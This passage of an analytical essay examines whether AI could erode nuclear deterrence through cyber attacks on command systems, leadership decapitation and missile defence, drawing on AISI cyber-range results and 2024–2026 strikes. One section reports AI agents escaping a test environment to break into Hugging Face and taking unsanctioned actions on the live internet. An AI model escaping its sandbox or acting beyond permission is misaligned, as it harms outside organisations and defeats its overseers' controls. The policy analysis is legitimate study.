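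Official audits show that American systems have weaknesses too. In 1979 a task group of the US Air Force's Strategic Air Command called the country's warning and communications systems "fragile". The unclassified summary of a 2015 audit of NC3, which Gartzke and Lindsay quote, said that "known capability gaps or deficiencies remain". In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on weapons more generally. Testers, who had the owner's permission as a foreign attacker would not, had found serious cyber weaknesses in nearly all the major weapons under development that the Pentagon tested between 2012 and 2017.

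Many parts of the American nuclear system are older than the web. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) warns that cyber problems will matter more as the United States modernises those parts.

### Why a secret advantage makes a poor threat

A capability that works only in secret is of little use for compellence, and Gartzke and Lindsay argue that cyber operations are an extreme example. They depend on flaws that the target does not know about. A threat detailed enough to be convincing would probably help the target find and fix those flaws, but a vague threat looks like a bluff. By contrast, a state can display its missiles because seeing them does not help an enemy stop them.

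Keeping the advantage secret creates a different danger. Suppose the leading state knows it has cut the chance of retaliation to 5 percent, while the lagging state still believes the chance is 90 percent. In a crisis, both have reason to stand firm, and each expects the other to back down. Gartzke and Lindsay analyze the possible outcomes.

| | NC3 is intact | An attacker has compromised NC3 |
|---|---|---|
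| Target detects nothing | Deterrence holds | Greater risk of war, because the target overrates its deterrent |
| Target detects a problem but cannot fix it | Rival can bluff | Rival can coerce for a short time |
| Target believes it has fixed the problem | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

In the middle row, the target may also fire its weapons before it loses them. Its concessions may not last, since it can withdraw them once it has repaired its systems. Gartzke and Lindsay consider the most dangerous pairing to be a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea.

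Their argument assumes that two nuclear rivals would otherwise agree about the balance of power. They admit this is a strong assumption. It fits the Cold War superpowers better than states that publish almost nothing about their arsenals. AI might also make a cyber capability's usefulness depend less on secrecy. States have reason to hide a way into a network partly because finding another can take years. A leading state whose AI could find a new one in days could reveal one as proof and still regain access, provided the target did not simply disconnect the network.

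### What AI models can do now

The best public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company. Results improved quickly after that, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and its report on two OpenAI models, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

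| Simulated network | Date of report | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: small, weakly defended company; 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview, 6 of 10; GPT-5.5, 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: industrial control systems | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
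| Zero Energy: company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed; GPT-5.6 Sol, none |

Mathur reports the Zero Energy run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 percent, which is still very high against a network that took five months to design, build and secure. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

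The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error let them reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The range had automated protection but no security staff to respond. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Larger budgets or human guidance might improve them.

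AI agents have also attacked real organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, describes this as the work of one model that discovered new vulnerabilities by itself. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 agents took part. Later that month, AISI's own agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 test attempts, according to a report quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026). Those attempts failed and caused no known harm. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

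Because the Hugging Face intrusion involved a working company, it is stronger evidence than a simulation that AI agents can get into real networks. It is not evidence that they can stay hidden in a network for years.

### Why nuclear networks are harder

Gaining access is the obvious difficulty. AISI gave its models a network connection to their target, but an attacker may have to reach a nuclear command network through a spy, a supplier or a cable on guarded territory. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) also stresses the difficulty of gaining remote access. The more varied the equipment, the more of this work the attacker has to repeat. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) says the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems. Some equipment may also be analogue, with no software to attack.

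An attacker also has to keep its access until a crisis comes. Suppose the defender has a 3 percent chance each month of finding a given piece of malware. That piece would then have about a one in three chance of lasting three years. If the attacker needs five pieces in separate systems, and the chances of finding each are independent, the chance that all five last three years is about 0.4 percent. Finding one would probably prompt a search for the rest. AI could help the attacker hide, but AISI's early cyber ranges had no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them is weak evidence of stealth.

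The attacker also cannot rehearse on the real target. It can build a copy, but the copy will be only as accurate as the attacker's intelligence about the system, and the defender may have since replaced a radio or changed a procedure. Shanahan says no current simulation can capture the complexity of the whole American system in a real crisis, and the United States knows far more about that system than a foreign attacker could. In the Zero Energy test, a model could try again after seeing that an attempt had failed, but an attacker may not be able to fully test malware that blocks launch orders before using it in a war.

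### When a few minutes are enough

These objections are strongest against a plan to disable retaliation by cyber attack alone. If missiles are already on their way to destroy the launchers, the malware may need to work for only a few minutes. In the earlier example, missiles left their silos with 6 minutes to spare, so a 7-minute delay would keep them there. To guard against false alarms, two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack, so an attacker might delay a genuine warning by disabling just one kind.

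A short delay in the warning would also help an attacker destroy missile trucks in garrison. Suppose the crews can drive off at 40 km/h as soon as they get the alarm. With 20 minutes' warning, a truck could be anywhere in an area of about 560 km², which would take 20 warheads of 100 kilotons to cover. If the alarm came 10 minutes later, the area would shrink to 140 km² and the attacker would need only 5 warheads.

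Sabotage could also make missile defence more effective. If it kept a surviving submarine from launching half of its 40 warheads, about 4 would get past the 44 American interceptors instead of about 18.

Delay does much less against a submarine on patrol, because its crew can fire days later. The attacker would have to block every order until it found the submarine, and some states have arranged to retaliate without a new order. The malware must also start at the right time. If it starts too late, the missiles launch anyway, and if it starts too early, the defender may take its failing sensors as a sign that an attack has begun.

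Scholars disagree about how the defender would respond. Schneider reports that most work on cyber operations and nuclear weapons predicts that such operations would make nuclear use more likely, while studies of past cyber operations find little escalation. The past operations are weak evidence here because hardly any threatened a state's ability to retaliate. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law allows the country to strike first if it judges that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming.

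### Whether AI helps defenders as much

AI can find flaws for defenders to fix as well as for attackers to exploit. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, considered how AI would change each, and concluded that there is no single answer. Defenders design their own networks and can monitor them, while attackers choose when to strike. Defenders also have to keep their systems reliable, which matters a great deal for NC3 because a hasty repair could block a launch order just as malware could.

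The United States is already bringing AI into the cybersecurity of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), according to an interview with analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp in War on the Rocks. A lagging state could do the same, but its models would be worse than the attacker's. A defender with GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, might miss flaws that an attacker with GPT-6 Astra would find.

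The lagging state can offset some of this disadvantage without AI. It can disconnect computers, keep old radio transmitters in service and send some orders by courier or landline. These measures are slow, so they suit a state with a submarine at sea much better than one that has to launch its missiles within half an hour.

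## Killing the leaders who could order retaliation

Even if communications work, someone has to order a nuclear launch. Decapitation means killing or isolating the people who could give that order. An attacker may hope that this will prevent retaliation, bring down the regime, or frighten the successors into giving way. Achieving one of these aims does not guarantee the others. If a missile killed North Korea's ruler, Kim Jong Un, and his generals chose a new leader without retaliating, the regime would still be in place. If one of the generals launched his missiles first, the regime might fall in the war that followed, but Seoul or Tokyo might be in ruins.

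A strike on a regime's leaders has the least time to work when its aim is to prevent retaliation. The regime can collapse months later, and a successor can back down after weeks, but a surviving officer with launch authority may need only minutes to retaliate.

### How AI helps find a leader

Some of the most detailed claims about AI's part in hunting leaders come from anonymous Israeli officials interviewed for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026). Israel's cyber unit broke into Iranian street cameras, payment systems and security databases, some of which listed where leaders would shelter in a crisis. Iran had also started routing its internet traffic through a few hubs so that it could cut off its own citizens, which made the traffic easier for spies to monitor. When Iran restricted its security guards' use of mobile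 phones, Israel lost some information, but only temporarily, because the guards still checked their phones as soon as their shifts ended.

According to the officials, a classified AI platform searches this material for clues to where leaders are and how they behave. Raz Zimmt, an Iran specialist at an Israeli research institute, said AI lets Israel exploit data that "was always available but was previously impossible to process". For example, a program might detect that four guards' phones go offline at the same time every week and that a street camera then records the same car outside the same building. A drone or satellite could check whether the car is still there.

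The officials had an obvious reason to impress Iran's surviving leaders, and they did not disclose how many targets the platform had found. Israel had also recruited informers inside the regime. It is hard to say how many of the leaders Israel would have found without AI.

AI can also shorten the time from sighting to strike, but the benefit depends on how close the weapon is. Suppose analysts need 40 minutes to confirm a sighting and an aircraft needs 120 minutes to arrive. Software that does the analysts' work in one minute cuts the total from 160 minutes to 121. If an armed drone is already overhead and can strike in five minutes, the same software cuts the total from 45 minutes to 6. Israel had drones over Iran constantly in 2026, after crippling Iran's air defences.

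The method works best in a country that produces a lot of data. North Korea has far fewer phones, cameras and electronic payments than Iran, so a program would have less to search. Its state media also usually report Kim's visits only after he has left.

### Leaders killed or seized from 2024 to 2026

#### Hezbollah

In September 2024 Israel detonated explosives hidden in thousands of pagers and radios belonging to Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese militia and political party. Israel then killed several of the group's top commanders and, on 27 September, Hassan Nasrallah, who had led it for 32 years. It killed his likely successor about a week later. How much AI contributed is unclear.

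Hezbollah named a new leader in October and kept firing rockets until late November, when it accepted a ceasefire without the truce in Gaza it had previously insisted on. Fear may have influenced the new leadership, but Israel had also destroyed many of the group's weapons and invaded southern Lebanon, so the killings cannot fully explain the concession.

#### Iran in 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day war with Iran by killing much of its high command. The war also included strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. The dead included Mohammad Bagheri, chief of the armed forces' general staff, and Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace force of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military body that protects the regime. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Hajizadeh moved from an office to a nearby apartment during the attack, and that Israel adjusted the strike to follow him.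 Israeli officials describe the campaign as an early example of what AI had added to their intelligence.

The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American think tank, thought the killings had seriously disrupted Iranian decision-making and might help explain why Iran had not yet responded meaningfully. But Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had already appointed replacements, and Iran fired missiles at Israel that night.

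#### Iran in 2026

Israel killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026, at the start of a larger war it fought alongside the United States. Israeli intelligence had monitored his almost weekly meetings with his closest advisers for much of the previous year. The CIA then learned that he was expected at a meeting in Tehran that Saturday morning, and the attackers brought the strike forward, a source told CBS News. The Israeli jets came from bases two hours away, so the planners had to know in advance where he would be.

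The jets used 30 precision munitions as well as ballistic missiles, according to a report carried by WHMI, an American radio station. The strikes also killed the defence minister, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards and more than a dozen other senior officials. By late March Israel claimed to have killed over 250 officials. The Pentagon also used AI, to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks.

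Iran's forces kept fighting. The day after Khamenei's death, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi described military units as "independent and somehow isolated", in an interview quoted in Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026). They were following general instructions their superiors had given in advance. Araghchi presented this independence as a strength, saying that bombing the capital had no effect on Iran's ability to wage war, according to The National (2026). But he also said that an attack on Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States, "was not our choice".

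The government survived too. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, although the same strike had badly wounded Mojtaba and he did not appear in public in the following months. In June he gave written permission for a memorandum with the United States that he said he opposed, Axios (2026) reported. After the memorandum was defunct, Araghchi admitted he had never met the new leader and said a six-person committee had made on-the-spot decisions in the negotiations, according to The Jerusalem Post. Six months into the war, PBS reported that Mojtaba Khamenei had surrounded himself with old allies and confirmed several acting commanders in their posts. He also ordered the two top military command bodies to merge, according to Iran International.

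The killings did not end the regime, and there is little sign that they frightened it into lasting concessions. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that more militant subordinates had often replaced the leaders who were killed.

#### Venezuela

In January 2026, American special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife in Caracas and took them to the United States to face drug charges. Venezuela's defence ministry said the raid killed 83 people, according to a *Guardian* article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

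The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US military had used Anthropic's AI model Claude in the operation, through the data company Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify this, and Anthropic told Fox News that it could not comment on any specific operation. It is also unclear what the model did. It might have helped find Maduro or summarised documents.

Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice-president, is the best recent example of a successor making concessions after an attack on a leader. She took over with most of the government still in place and began cooperating with Washington over oil.

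### What changes when the target has nuclear weapons

Hezbollah, Iran and Venezuela did not have nuclear weapons. The cases are good evidence that an attacker can find and reach leaders who know they are in danger, but weaker evidence that it could do so on a day of its choosing. "Nobody can explain" why Khamenei was above ground when he died, an Israeli official said. He was there even though his compound had bunkers beneath it, talks with the United States had broken off and American forces had gathered nearby.

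A patient attacker that wants only to kill the leader needs just one such lapse, but an attacker that also wants to disarm the country needs the lapse to come when it can destroy the missile trucks and submarines.

Mistakes would also be far more dangerous. In early March Israel bombed a building in the city of Qom where dozens of clerics were expected to discuss Khamenei's successor. They had met online instead and were unharmed. An Israeli official said afterwards that the strike was meant only to stop the meeting. A similar miss against a nuclear-armed government would leave alive people who could order retaliation and had just learned that someone was trying to kill them.

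The disruption in June 2025 lasted less than a day. Like a brief cyber attack, a delay that short would do little against a submarine on patrol, but a state could lose its silo-based missiles while its officers worked out who was in charge. Decapitation is therefore much more dangerous when combined with a disarming strike than on its own.

A nuclear-armed state could guard against this by giving its missile crews advance instructions like those the Iranian units had. The attack on Oman illustrates the risk of doing so. A stray strike on a mediator is embarrassing when the weapon is conventional, but a nuclear one would kill a great many people and might bring another country into the war.

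### How retaliation can outlive the leadership

In Britain, each new prime minister writes identical letters of last resort to the commanders of the four missile submarines. If a commander concludes that an attack has destroyed the government, he opens a safe and reads his letter. It may tell him to retaliate, hold fire, use his own judgement or place himself under an ally's command. Nobody but the writer knows what the letters say, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. An attacker that killed the whole cabinet would still face a hidden submarine whose orders it did not know. The arrangement suits submarines because their crews have time to be sure of what has happened.

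Pre-delegation means authorising other people in advance to launch under certain conditions. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave some senior American commanders this authority in case an attack cut them off from him. Pre-delegation makes it harder to prevent retaliation by killing leaders, but each additional person with authority could launch by mistake. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of killing each person before he can give an order, and each person has a 1 percent chance of launching by mistake in a crisis. The table uses these invented numbers and treats the events as independent.

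| People able to order a launch | Attacker kills all of them in time | At least one launches by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1% |
| 3 | 73% | 3% |
| 10 | 35% | 10% |

If all ten people attend the same meeting, as Khamenei and his advisers did, one strike may kill them all. Naming more people then adds danger without much protection.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, with sensors to detect a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the system would automatically pass launch authority to a lower-level official on duty if it detected an attack and could not contact the leadership. In most accounts, that official could then launch rockets that would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Russia is widely thought to have kept the system.

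Perimeter was only partly automatic, since a person still had to decide whether to launch. It was also designed to respond to a nuclear attack, so its sensors might not detect a strike that killed the leadership with drones and conventional missiles. Russia would then depend on a surviving successor or commander with the authority to launch. An attacker that could kill all of these people by conventional means might therefore avoid triggering Perimeter, but it would have to be sure it had found them all.

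### North Korea's launch rules

North Korea's September 2022 nuclear law gives Kim sole authority over nuclear weapons. Under the law, if an enemy attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. Ankit Panda, a nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, said the message to Washington and Seoul was that killing the leadership would not protect them from retaliation (The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*).

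The law does not explain how this would work. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), an analysis published by 38 North, a website about North Korea, sets out five possible arrangements, each with drawbacks for Kim.

| Arrangement | What happens if Kim can no longer give orders | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Commanders carry out an order he prepared earlier | Inflexible, and gives enemies a strong reason to target him |
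| Devolution | A named successor decides | The successor might become a rival, or decide not to retaliate |
| Delegation | Commanders settle the details of a launch he has already ordered | He may die before giving the order, or give it too soon |
| Pre-delegation | Commanders may launch under conditions he set beforehand | Greater risk of a mistaken launch |
| Hybrid | Commanders of short-range weapons may launch | Long-range weapons still depend on him |

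According to the analysis, the law comes closest to the automatic arrangement. But the law also mentions a nuclear command organisation whose members Kim appoints to help him with decisions, so people would probably still be involved. Panda thought the wording might mean that a senior official would take over launch authority, but the 2022 analysis found no sign of a plan to pass authority to a successor.

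North Korea's revised constitution, adopted in March 2026, explicitly allows delegation. Under Article 89, Kim "may delegate" the use of nuclear weapons to a state nuclear command body, in North Korea Leadership Watch's translation. North Korea published the text in November, confirming changes that South Korea had reported in May, according to *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026).

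Some press reports overstate what Article 89 of the constitution contains. The News International quotes the nuclear law's clause on automatic retaliation alongside a professor's remark that the policy is now in the constitution. Article 89 contains no such clause, and it allows Kim to delegate but does not require it.

Analysts disagree about how much has changed. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) describes delegation as new and suggests that it may help scattered missile units retaliate after losing contact with Pyongyang. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says it is highly probable that the article merely publicises plans that have existed for years. The timing fits either reading. North Korea adopted the text about three weeks after Khamenei's death, so the strike on Tehran may have made Kim more eager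 to advertise his plans, but the 2022 law already provided for retaliation.

### South Korea's plan to strike the northern leadership

South Korea has long declared that it could attack the North's leaders. Its three-part strategy combines missile defence with "Kill Chain", a plan to strike missiles that appear ready to launch, and "Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation", a threat to attack the leadership in response to a nuclear attack. South Korean and American forces have also simulated decapitation strikes in joint exercises, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*.

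Israel kept its plan to kill Khamenei secret because it wanted to carry it out, whereas South Korea publicizes its plan partly to deter Kim, who may fear dying more than losing a city. But the publicity also gives him time to prepare. When North Korea passed the 2022 law, he cited Kill Chain as a sign of worsening tensions (Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use*).

Each country's plans could trigger the other's, since North Korea's law lets it strike first if it expects an attack. In a crisis, Kim might move missile trucks out of their garrisons because he fears a strike. South Korea might take this for preparation to launch and get ready to hit the trucks, which might convince Kim that a strike was coming. Better AI would make South Korea's threat more believable if it helped locate Kim, but it would also give him a reason to delegate launch authority sooner.

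### Whether one-man rule makes a regime easier to disarm

A personalist regime looks like the easiest to decapitate because one ruler controls the important decisions and appointments. North Korea's Kim Jong Un also seems to have little trust in his generals. He has replaced senior officers far more often than his father and grandfather did, according to a 2022 analysis by 38 North.

Iran is a poor test because it was never purely a one-man regime. It had a body of clerics to choose a new supreme leader, and councils and commanders who could run a war in the meantime. Its survival fits political scientist Jenna Jordan's finding that militant groups with bureaucracies and popular support usually outlast their leaders. But Patrick Johnston, another political scientist, found that removing insurgent leaders helped governments win. Neither finding shows whether officers would launch nuclear weapons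 after their ruler's death.

If Kim Jong Un were killed, his officers might not retaliate. A dead ruler can't punish disobedience, and a general who holds his fire may hope to survive or even take power. Kim can reduce this risk by giving officers a prepared order instead of a choice, or by giving several people the authority to launch so that one loyal officer is enough. He has more reason to do this than a president with a legal successor, but sharing the authority could also help someone overthrow him. Bringing down a sole ruler is therefore easier than being sure of preventing retaliation, because an attacker that doesn't know what orders he has left must allow for someone obeying them.

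How well those orders would work depends on whether the attack comes during a crisis. According to 38 North, an automatic system would probably involve keeping warheads and missiles apart, under separate chains of command, so that nobody could use them without Kim's permission. In a crisis, he could order crews to mount the warheads on the missiles and disperse. If an attack killed him outside a crisis, his prepared order might reach crews who had missiles but no warheads.

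## How many warheads must get through to deter

Even if an attacker strikes a state's missiles, command system and leadership, a few warheads may survive and get past the attacker's interceptors. Whether a few are enough to deter the attacker depends on how much damage its leaders consider unacceptable. Serious estimates of the number needed have ranged from one bomb to several hundred.

### What counts as unacceptable damage

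Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, set the best-known high threshold. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a 1967 speech, he said the United States must be able to absorb a surprise attack and still damage the attacker so badly that its society was "simply no longer viable in twentieth-century terms". He called this ability assured destruction. His officials took it to mean killing 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, which draws on a book by two of those officials.

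These officials calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Another 100 would raise the totals to 21 percent of the population and 72 percent of industry. Each warhead in the first hundred would kill about 370,000 people on average, compared with about 150,000 for each in the second. McNamara's threshold lies roughly where extra warheads stop adding much destruction. That helped him decide how many to buy, but it is not evidence of how much damage Soviet leaders would have accepted.

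McNamara also wanted to limit spending. William Kaufmann, one of his advisers, called assured destruction "a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*. An interviewee told the Boston public broadcaster WGBH that a full counterforce strategy would have required endless new weapons, and that McNamara had set his criterion "with an ample margin of safety".

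McNamara's private threshold was far lower. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, he decided that one Soviet warhead on one American city was unacceptable, according to Shapley's biography *Promise and Power* (1993). McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, took the same view publicly in 1969, writing that leaders would recognise in advance that a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb on one of their own cities was a catastrophic blunder. In 1978 he called think-tank analysts who set acceptable levels of loss "inhuman", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Bundy Discusses Nuclear Weapons*.

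One of McNamara's own calculations illustrates the gap. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written for the 1968 budget, he considered a hypothetical Soviet force after an American first strike. Under the very cautious assumptions a Soviet planner might make, that force would kill fewer than 10 percent of Americans. McNamara allowed that Moscow might find this an unsatisfactory deterrent. But 10 percent was then about 20 million people, and it is hard to imagine Johnson starting a war that would kill anything like that many.

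Smaller nuclear powers cannot meet McNamara's standard and have relied on something closer to Bundy's. This policy, called minimum deterrence, means keeping only enough weapons to make an attack do the attacker more harm than good. French strategists argued in the 1960s that France only had to threaten more damage than conquering France was worth. For decades, Britain based its plans on being able to destroy Moscow. If the 40 or so warheads on Britain's patrolling submarine yield 100 kilotons each, they can do about as much blast damage as nine one-megaton warheads (40 × 0.1^(2/3)). That is less than a tenth of the smaller attack in the American calculations.

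Strategists disagree about how much an attacker gains by destroying most, but not all, of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academics think destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10 percent would devastate the United States. The rival view, known as damage limitation, has long been US government policy, and its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Both views can be right, because a government already in a nuclear war would much rather lose two cities than 20 but might still refuse to start a war in which it would lose two.

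### Putting the methods together

The attacker's methods combine in one formula:

expected arrivals = warheads × share surviving × share launched × share not intercepted

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear, from operating safely in peacetime to destroying its targets. He was partly answering a journalist's claim that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that each bomber, even in a very strong shelter, would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack.

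Suppose an attacker destroys 90 percent of a rival's warheads, prevents the launch of 20 percent of the survivors and intercepts 90 percent of those launched. The three shares in the formula are then 10, 80 and 10 percent. These round numbers are illustrative, since nobody can estimate any of the three with much confidence.

| Warheads | Comparable arsenal | Survive | Launched | Expected arrivals | Chance that at least one arrives |
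|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | North Korea's (about 60) | 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 600 | China's (620) | 60 | 48 | 4.8 | 99% |
| 1,500 | Russia's deployed warheads (about 1,800) | 150 | 120 | 12 | practically 100% |

The last column assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently. Each has a 0.8 percent chance of arriving, so the chance that at least one of 50 arrives is 1 − 0.992^50, or about 33 percent.

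None of these arsenals comes close to meeting McNamara's criterion after such an attack, but the two larger ones still deter by Bundy's. The smallest leaves the attacker with a one in three chance of losing a city, a risk most leaders would refuse unless they had an enormous amount to gain.

To limit expected arrivals from the 600-warhead rival to 0.4, the attacker would have to intercept about 99.2 percent of the 48 warheads launched. If each interceptor had an independent 55 percent chance of success and there were no decoys, that would take six interceptors per warhead, or 288 in all. With a 90 percent chance of success, it would still take three per warhead, or 144. The United States has 44 interceptors of its main type, enough to fire 11 at each of the four warheads launched from the smallest arsenal. Using the same interception rate for all three arsenals therefore overstates the attacker's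 chances against the larger ones.

The attacker could instead spread the improvement over all its methods, for example by destroying 96 percent of the warheads, blocking 65 percent of launches and intercepting 96 percent of the rest. Pimpale relies on missile defence to stop whatever survives. He imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit and thousands more on the ground, which he thinks AI could make affordable for a superpower.

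The number of warheads expected to get through should also include those that would land on the attacker's allies. *Consequences TN War 1961*, an American paper, estimated that surviving Soviet weapons could kill 9 million people in the United States. Poor targeting would probably halve that, and evacuating cities might halve it again. But surviving shorter-range weapons could also deliver 45 two-megaton bombs to Western Europe and kill about 35 million people there.

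### Why independence misleads

Warheads survive or are destroyed in groups. If all 50 are on a single submarine, the attacker destroys either all of them or none. Interceptors may also all work or all fail. The next table uses the same three shares, so the average is still 0.4 arrivals.

| How failures occur | Chance that at least one arrives | Average number if any arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Every warhead independently | 33% | 1.2 |
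| One submarine, interceptors independent | 8% | 5 |
| One submarine, interceptors all work or all fail | 0.8% | 50 |

Linked failures make complete success more likely but also make failure worse, as they do for launchers and interceptors considered separately. A leader who would risk losing one city might still refuse a 0.8 percent chance of 50 warheads getting through.

A single wrong assumption can also make every share worse for the attacker at once. For example, the attacker may believe that its rival suspects nothing when a spy has revealed the plan, and the rival has dispersed its trucks, given its crews standing orders and fitted new decoys. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of such a leak, and that it would change the three shares to 50, 90 and 50 percent. Against 600 warheads, the attacker should expect 135 arrivals if the plan has leaked and 4.8 if it has not, for a weighted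 average of about 18.

Separate teams studying submarines, cyber attack and missile defence could each get their average share right and still give the president far too low an estimate of how many warheads would arrive. The average shares are 14, 81 and 14 percent, and multiplying them gives only 9.5 warheads. The true figure is nearly twice as high because the bad outcomes happen together.

### Confidence in a plan nobody can rehearse

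A disarming strike might work even if nobody had good enough reason beforehand to believe it would. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a president could be certain an AI system had found every Chinese nuclear weapon only if he were also certain it had seen through every countermeasure. If the plan depends on five claims and the president will accept only a 1 percent risk that any of them is wrong, he needs to be about 99.8 percent sure of each, assuming the errors are independent.

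The leading state could build confidence in its tracking by practising everything except the attack. Each day, its AI system might predict where certain missile trucks are, and a drone could check. After 3,000 correct predictions in a row, analysts could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 0.1 percent, if the predictions were independent. With ten trucks a day, that would take 300 days. The US Navy gained much of its confidence about Soviet submarines in a similar way, by following them for years.

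Such a record would cover only launchers the system already knew about. The system would make no predictions about a truck it had never noticed, so missing that truck would not count as an error. (Submarines are easier to count, since they leave from a few ports and satellite images often show which berths are empty.) The practice would also take place in peacetime, and a rival may save its best decoys and hiding places for a war. Watching ordinary patrols for 300 days would not reveal them.

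Better simulations would let a leading state model an attack thousands of times under different assumptions, find out which errors would be disastrous, and send spies to check those assumptions. But if every run relied on the same false report about where a submarine patrols, every result would be wrong in the same way. Several AI systems trained on the same intelligence could share the mistake too.

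Repeated tracking could therefore give a leader good reason to trust the search, but much less reason to trust the whole strike. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that a large technological lead might make a successful strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk.

The lagging state should not take too much comfort from its rival's uncertainty. "It is important not to confuse our uncertainty with his," Wohlstetter warned. An aggressor can study the defender's weak points and choose when to attack, while the defender may not know how accurate the aggressor's missiles are. If a rival's AI system had tracked the lagging state's trucks correctly for 300 days, that state might not know that the rival was becoming more confident.

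### Who would accept more risk

A government that expects to suffer a nuclear attack anyway may accept a risk it would refuse in peacetime. In the 600-warhead example, an expected 4.8 warheads arrive if the government strikes first. If the rival launched first, it would have lost no warheads, and 48 would arrive at the same launch and interception rates. A leader who cared only about minimizing expected arrivals would do better to strike first once he put the chance of a full attack above 10 percent (4.8 ÷ 48).

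That threshold is the share of the rival's warheads that would survive a first strike. The threshold is higher in wartime, because a rival that is already fighting will have dispersed its forces. If 40 percent of the warheads would survive, the leader would have to think a full attack at least 40 percent likely to justify striking first. But 480 missiles would overwhelm a defence that can handle 48, so waiting could be much worse than the example implies.

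Pimpale suggests that authoritarian regimes may also be more willing to absorb losses. A dictator does not have to face voters after losing a city. The Soviet Union's survival of the Second World War, in which it lost around 27 million people, might also affect his judgement. But a dictator may highly value his capital, his security services and his own life, and Britain's plan to destroy Moscow threatened all of these. Leaders of democracies have taken nuclear risks as well. *The Nuclear Seduction* argues that American and Soviet leaders were both sometimes willing to risk a nuclear war, even though they seem to have understood that it would probably devastate their societies.

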